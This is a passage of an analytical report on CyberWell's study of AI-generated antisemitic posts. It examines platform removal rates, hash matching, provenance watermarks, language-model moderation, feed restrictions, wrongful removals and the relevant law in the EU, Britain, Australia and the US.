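None of these other studies looked specifically at AI-generated posts, but their ranking of the platforms matches CyberWell's. TikTok came first in every study that compared removal rates at TikTok, Meta and X in 2025 or 2026, so its lead is unlikely to be a quirk of CyberWell's sample. The studies don't agree on the removal rates themselves, and a person who reports one of these videos on Instagram shouldn't expect anything like a 67% chance that Meta will remove it.

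### How long did removal take?

CyberWell infers that platforms often removed posts late from the number of views the posts had already gained. The report doesn't include how long any post stayed online. A video that TikTok deleted within an hour counts the same towards the 88.2% as one deleted after three months.

Before a platform removes a post, somebody has to report it or the platform's software has to find it, and then the platform has to make a decision. AKVAH's study suggests that the decision can be quick. TikTok answered AKVAH's reports of rule-breaking posts in less than 24 hours on average. Facebook took about a week to answer ordinary reports but less than a day to answer reports of illegal content. These times include replies that refused to remove the post.

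If CyberWell's reports received answers at least as quickly, much of the delay came before anyone had complained. Some of it may reflect CyberWell's own schedule. CyberWell could not have reported a YouTube video from June 2025 through the priority channel until the last three months of the year, by which time most of its viewers had probably already seen it. Large view counts therefore can't show how quickly a platform responded to a report. The timing of CyberWell's reports doesn't excuse YouTube, which has far more means of finding such videos than a small nonprofit in Tel Aviv.

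The removal rate also depends on when CyberWell made its final check, because the rate can only rise over time unless platforms restore posts. A post from June 2025 had many more months to be removed than one from February 2026. CyberWell doesn't give the date of the check or say whether it checked every post on the same day.

Most of these questions could be answered by knowing when each post was uploaded, when CyberWell reported it and when it disappeared. CyberWell tracks how long posts stay up as part of its normal work, so it should have at least some of these dates. It could use them to calculate the share of posts each company removed within a day or a week of a report, and how long posts had been online before anyone reported them. The time before a report matters more at Meta than it used to, because since January 2025 the company has relied on other people to find many of the less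 serious violations.

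## Would the report's recommendations work?

CyberWell makes thirteen recommendations. It asks platforms to state that their hate rules cover AI-generated posts, detect antisemitism in AI-made video, audio and images, limit how far their algorithms spread it, catch re-uploads, teach moderators about coded antisemitism, and stop accepting disclaimers as an excuse. It asks AI companies to define hate and protected groups more clearly, test their models for coded hate before release, and publish more about their safeguards. It asks governments to make AI companies disclose risks, coordinate AI law with platform law, protect young people from harmful AI content, and require a standard way of identifying AI-generated media.

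The requests for clearer rules are the easiest to follow and probably the least useful. OpenAI's two video tools behaved very differently under the same policy, and TikTok's AI clause made no visible difference to the platform's removal rate.

None of the thirteen recommendations includes a deadline, a cost or a target. A platform could claim to have strengthened its detection, and nobody outside the company could disprove it. A target such as removing 90% of identical copies within a day would be much easier to check.

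### Catching re-uploads

Platforms already have a method for detecting new uploads of files they have banned. Software turns each banned file into a hash (a short string of bits), stores the hash and compares it with the hash of every new upload. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview from the British communications regulator, describes two kinds. Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Perceptual hashes summarise what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

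To compare two perceptual hashes, the software counts the bits that differ and declares a match if the count is below a set limit. A higher limit catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a very large image dataset, shows both kinds of error. Its hash was robust to mild compression, resizing and small overlays but sensitive to flips, crops and changes of colour. It also produced hashes only one bit apart for unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee and a coffee mug. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* reports the same weakness to cropping in a Microsoft tool that platforms use to find images of child sexual abuse.

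Someone who mirrors a banned clip and trims its edges has a good chance of getting it past a simple matching system. A platform can make this harder by hashing many frames of each video along with its soundtrack, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that this takes far more storage than hashing a single image. It also recommends that people check possible matches, which adds to the cost. Most people who repost a joke probably don't bother to edit it, so matching should still catch many copies. CyberWell doesn't say how many of the 307 posts were copies of something a platform had already removed, so it's unknown how much matching would have reduced this dataset.

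CyberWell's main example of redistribution calls for a tool other than hash matching. Its analysts found one creator's Sora watermark on videos from at least three TikTok accounts, and CyberWell took this as a sign that such material keeps circulating after platforms act against individual accounts. But of the two videos it describes, one mocks the gas chambers and the other is a fake film trailer about Jews secretly controlling governments, so a hash of the first would never match the second. The analysts could connect them because the watermark named the creator.

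Platforms could also search for such watermarks, as CyberWell suggests, and send the videos they find to a moderator. Deleting every video with the same mark would be a mistake, since the mark's owner may also make harmless videos, and someone hostile to the owner could add the mark to a hateful video. Anyone can also crop the mark out. Sora has closed, so this particular mark will appear mainly on old videos.

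### Marks that machines can read

CyberWell's request for a standard way of identifying AI media depends on marks that are harder to crop, such as a record attached to the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main standard, which comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. A camera or AI tool adds a signed statement of where the file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. The signature makes tampering detectable, but screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the whole record, so a missing record proves nothing about the file's origin or editing. Even an intact record describes only the file's history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes this from authenticity, which is whether the picture truthfully represents an event.

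Invisible watermarks are the other kind. The AI tool slightly changes the pixels or sound in a way that people don't notice but the right software can detect. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Google's version, SynthID, had marked over 100 billion items by May 2026 and that Google was extending it to OpenAI and other companies. Determined people can remove these marks as well.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested what platforms do with both kinds. On September 21, 2026, they used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from new accounts. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable sign of their origin. After 24 hours, platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. TikTok, where CyberWell found many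 Sora videos, labelled neither of the two files made with OpenAI's tools, although both carried signs it could have read.

When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. This is a good reason to prefer invisible watermarks to attached records, at least until platforms stop deleting the records.

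The platforms seem to be improving. A smaller test by the publication Indicator earlier in 2026 found that Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads and TikTok about a third, though it used different files. But controlled uploads are an easy case because nobody has tried to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts they found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

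Better labels would help mainly with posts that try to deceive, such as the fabricated photographs of victims. Machine-readable marks could also help research on all kinds of AI-generated antisemitism. If platforms published the number of marked uploads each month, CyberWell could compare its count of antisemitic AI posts with the growth of AI content overall, which it can't do now.

### Language models as moderators

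Detecting coded antisemitism requires software that can interpret a post, and companies have begun using large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) for this. Meta announced its plans in March 2026, and as of June it intended LLMs to handle most of its content and advertising review by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

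The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry on October 1 into the use of LLMs in content moderation. It said in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it had early, confidential access to Meta's system and would produce guidance for the whole industry, but it has given no date for its report. The Board expects LLMs to reduce wrongful removals and handle less common languages better, but also says that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which make up much of CyberWell's dataset.

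CyberWell sent the Board five proposals in October. It wants companies to

- train and test models with help from subject experts,
- check every part of a platform, including comments, usernames, images and audio,
- test models on dialects, slang and irony in many languages,
- send complex cases to human reviewers, especially after violent events, and
- publish error rates and the results of appeals, and explain removals to users.

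The first proposal would create work for CyberWell, which is building datasets and evaluation tools for platforms. The proposal is still sensible, because a general moderator may not know why a juice box emoji can stand for Jews. But a model trained on CyberWell's labels would also learn its disputed judgments about Israel and apply them to millions of posts. Platforms could reduce this risk by asking groups that disagree about the definition of antisemitism to label the same posts, then having people review those where the labels differ.

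The examples CyberWell submitted are its strongest argument for its second and third proposals. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes comments under a news report about the murder of two Israeli embassy workers, some of which praised "the half moustache guy", meaning Hitler. A filter that checks only the comment would probably miss the reference, but a model that also processes the news report might catch it. In another example, an Arabic-speaking user put dots between letters to defeat a word search. Current models can often read such text, so they should work better than lists of banned words.

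Different models may not reach the same decision about the same content. In the 2025 study that CyberWell cites, Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems more than a million generated sentences about 125 groups. The systems often differed on whether a sentence was hateful. Newer models probably interpret the sentences better, but some of the differences are over how insulting a sentence must be to count as hate, which more capable models won't settle.

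Wrong flags are also a bigger problem when a model checks every post. Suppose one post in a thousand is antisemitic, and a model catches 90% of those posts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million posts, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong. If the same model checked only posts that users had reported, and 30% of those were antisemitic, about 97% of its flags would be right. Reported posts include many borderline cases, so the actual figure would be lower, but the difference would still be large.

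User reports therefore look like a better place to start than searching every upload. Platforms handle ordinary reports badly, in some cases because they lack the capacity to review them. A model could screen every report within seconds and pass the difficult ones to a person. This wouldn't help with posts that nobody reports, which are probably the majority. Cohen Montemayor, citing an American Jewish Committee survey, told The Jerusalem Post that only one in three Jews who encounter antisemitism online report it. She objects to rules that depend on the people under attack for enforcement.

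### Holding posts back from the feed

CyberWell also wants platforms to limit the spread of suspicious posts until someone has reviewed them. Software would score each new upload, and the platform would keep posts above a certain score out of recommendations but leave them on the user's page. This is one of CyberWell's better ideas, because removing a video after 300,000 people have watched it achieves little.

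CyberWell proposes temporarily limiting a post's visibility at the start, then deciding what to do with it. This doesn't contradict its criticism of X for limiting the visibility of hateful posts instead of removing them, because X uses the limit as a final penalty and often applies it after a post has already spread. X's record shows that a late restriction is a poor substitute for removal, but not how well an early one would work.

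A platform can't hold back a video that its software doesn't flag, so the best-disguised posts would still reach the feed. Holding back videos would also harm some innocent users. A satirical clip about the morning's news may be worthless if it's delayed until the next day, and its creator might never learn why nobody saw it.

One answer to that complaint is that the right to speak doesn't include a right to have a company recommend your speech to strangers. This argument is persuasive when a platform delays recommending a post for an hour, particularly after an attack, when false stories spread quickly, but it is weaker for long or secret restrictions. On TikTok, where most viewing comes from recommendations, keeping a small account out of the feed has almost the same effect as removing its posts. A platform could address most of the complaint by telling users about the restriction, lifting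 it automatically after a fixed time unless a reviewer decided otherwise, and publishing how often it held back posts that turned out to be allowed.

### What stricter enforcement removes by mistake

Free-expression groups object that broader rules and more automation also remove satire, teaching, political argument and posts that condemn hatred. Ofcom notes that perceptual hashing, a file-matching method, compares how images look rather than what they depict. It also can't identify why someone posted them. CyberWell's report includes screenshots of antisemitic posts. If CyberWell posted the same pictures on Instagram to warn people, a matching system could remove them along with the originals.

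The best-documented mistakes concern Palestinians. In 2021, the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh collected 500 complaints about restricted posts in about two weeks, according to CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023). Meta then commissioned an independent audit, which concluded in 2022 that the company had moderated Arabic posts disproportionately and harmed Palestinians' ability to share information. In one case, an outside moderator confused the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, with an armed group of a similar name and added #AlAqsa to a block list. People searching for news about the mosque could no longer find the hashtag.

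In the seven weeks after October 7, 2023, 7amleh received more than 1,400 further reports, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022. These were unconfirmed complaints of errors, made when people were posting far more about the conflict. The audit is stronger evidence because its investigators examined Meta's system from the inside.

The EFF, an American digital-rights group, focuses on pressure from governments. It writes that Israeli authorities sent platforms 9,500 removal requests between October 7 and November 14, 2023, and that Meta, which received 60% of them, reportedly complied with 94%, or roughly 5,400 requests. The figure shows how easily a government can influence what stays online without going to court, though not how many removals were wrong, since some of the posts may have been Hamas propaganda that Meta's rules clearly forbid.

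The EFF also describes how Meta removed posts that used "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", to refer to people Meta classified as dangerous. The Oversight Board found the blanket ban disproportionate and told Meta to end it. In a case about "From the river to the sea", the EFF asked the Board to have each post judged individually. CyberWell has lobbied against that slogan, so the two groups disagree about what platforms should let people say, and better software can't resolve that.

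Language models could make some of these mistakes less common, since a model that reads a whole post should easily distinguish a reference to a mosque from a reference to a militia. But *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a study by the European civil-liberties organisation ECNL, warns that LLMs are more likely to flag posts by minorities and activists unfairly, and that weak testing across languages makes this worse. Platforms could settle much of the argument by publishing error rates for each language, as CyberWell recommends.

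Human experts disagree about hard cases too. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a Facebook video in which an AI-generated copy of a Scottish councillor welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women". In September 2026, a majority of the Board ruled that this was hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole of sexual violence. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved the stronger protection given to political speech. CyberWell's fake election video, with a candidate for mayor and a jug of blood, raises the same issue, although the blood libel makes it much harder to deny that the video attacks a religious group.

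No person at Meta reviewed the councillor's video until the Board took up the case, even though she had reported it herself. Bell (2026) writes in Engadget that the Board wants Meta to prioritize reported AI content. This modest change would pose little risk to free expression, because it would affect which reports moderators read first and leave the rules as they are.

### What the law already requires

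The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places the heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including all five in CyberWell's study. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to people's fundamental rights. Companies can largely choose how to do this, as long as their measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must also apply their own published rules. Whether a post is illegal depends mostly on national law. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for example, but a cartoon portraying a Jew as greedy may be lawful in many countries.

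Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to put machine-readable marks in everything their tools produce. Tools already on the market had until December 2, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

People who use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose that they used it, but the law exempts anyone acting in a purely personal capacity. That exemption would presumably cover most users who posted the "promised 3,000 years ago" joke, though it might not cover the Instagram user who sold antisemitic merchandise.

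In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including material that stirs up racial or religious hatred, and to remove it when they learn of it. They must also protect children from some legal material, including abuse based on race or religion. Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Like the DSA, the law covers users' posts whether or not they were made with AI. Its rules for children are closer to CyberWell's recommendation on youth exposure than anything in the AI Act, and could apply to mocking cartoons that are legal for adults to see.

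CyberWell says Australia's AI policy relies mainly on existing laws and a voluntary safety standard. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets a regulator order the removal of severe abuse aimed at a particular adult, and of some extreme material, such as content that promotes terrorism. A caricature of Jews in general doesn't target a particular person, so the rule on abuse doesn't cover it. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. If the age checks work, children will see less recommended content of every kind.

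American law gives governments much less power to act. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech unless it is a genuine threat or is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action, and Section 230, a federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as the platform's own expression, but left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Meta may therefore keep antisemitic videos out of its recommendations, but courts would probably strike down a law requiring it to do so.

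CyberWell's call for compulsory transparency faces legal difficulties in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, finding that those parts probably violated the First Amendment. Rules that require companies to disclose technical facts, such as how they test their models, may be easier to defend.

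Compulsory disclosure can also produce data of little use. The DSA makes platforms record their moderation decisions in a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't isolate decisions to label AI content on any of the four platforms they studied. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown of decisions about synthetic media. A law that specified which figures platforms must publish, such as the number of hateful AI posts removed within a day, would be more useful than a general duty of transparency.

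### Is there a gap between AI law and platform law?

CyberWell claims that governments regulate AI developers and social media platforms separately, and so neglect what happens when AI-generated hate reaches a feed. This is only partly true in Europe. The DSA lists labelling deceptive AI content as one way platforms can reduce risk, and its wording closely matches the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. The AI Act requires AI content to be marked, largely so that platforms and others can detect it later. If a platform has its own AI generator, as X does with Grok, the DSA's duty to assess the design of the service should cover that tool.

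But this connection is about deception, and hateful content doesn't have to be deceptive. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, a deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The invented picture of the injured man at Bondi Beach fits that definition, but the cartoon squirrel robbing a bank and an animated trailer about a concentration camp do not. Rijsbosch and colleagues also saw potentially harmful posts that fell outside the definition, including stylised pictures of politicians.

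Neither the DSA nor the marking rules require an independent video generator to refuse a request for an antisemitic caricature. Lawmakers can regulate what a tool produces, as the EU did on December 2 when it banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes publishing such images a crime, as Gao and colleagues note, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. But sexual images made without consent are much easier to define than hateful jokes. A law that required tools to refuse antisemitic satire would need a definition of antisemitism that officials could enforce, which is the use Stern warned against.

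The more practical gap is that the DSA doesn't explicitly require platforms to keep or read the marks that developers in the EU must now put in every file. Most of the marks in the September test disappeared after upload. The Commission's election guidelines only recommend that labels stay attached when people reshare a post. China already requires labels on all AI-generated content that people publish online. From January 2027, a California law is due to require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and show it to users, and to bar them from knowingly removing it. Repeating the upload test after that date would show whether a legal duty changes what platforms do.
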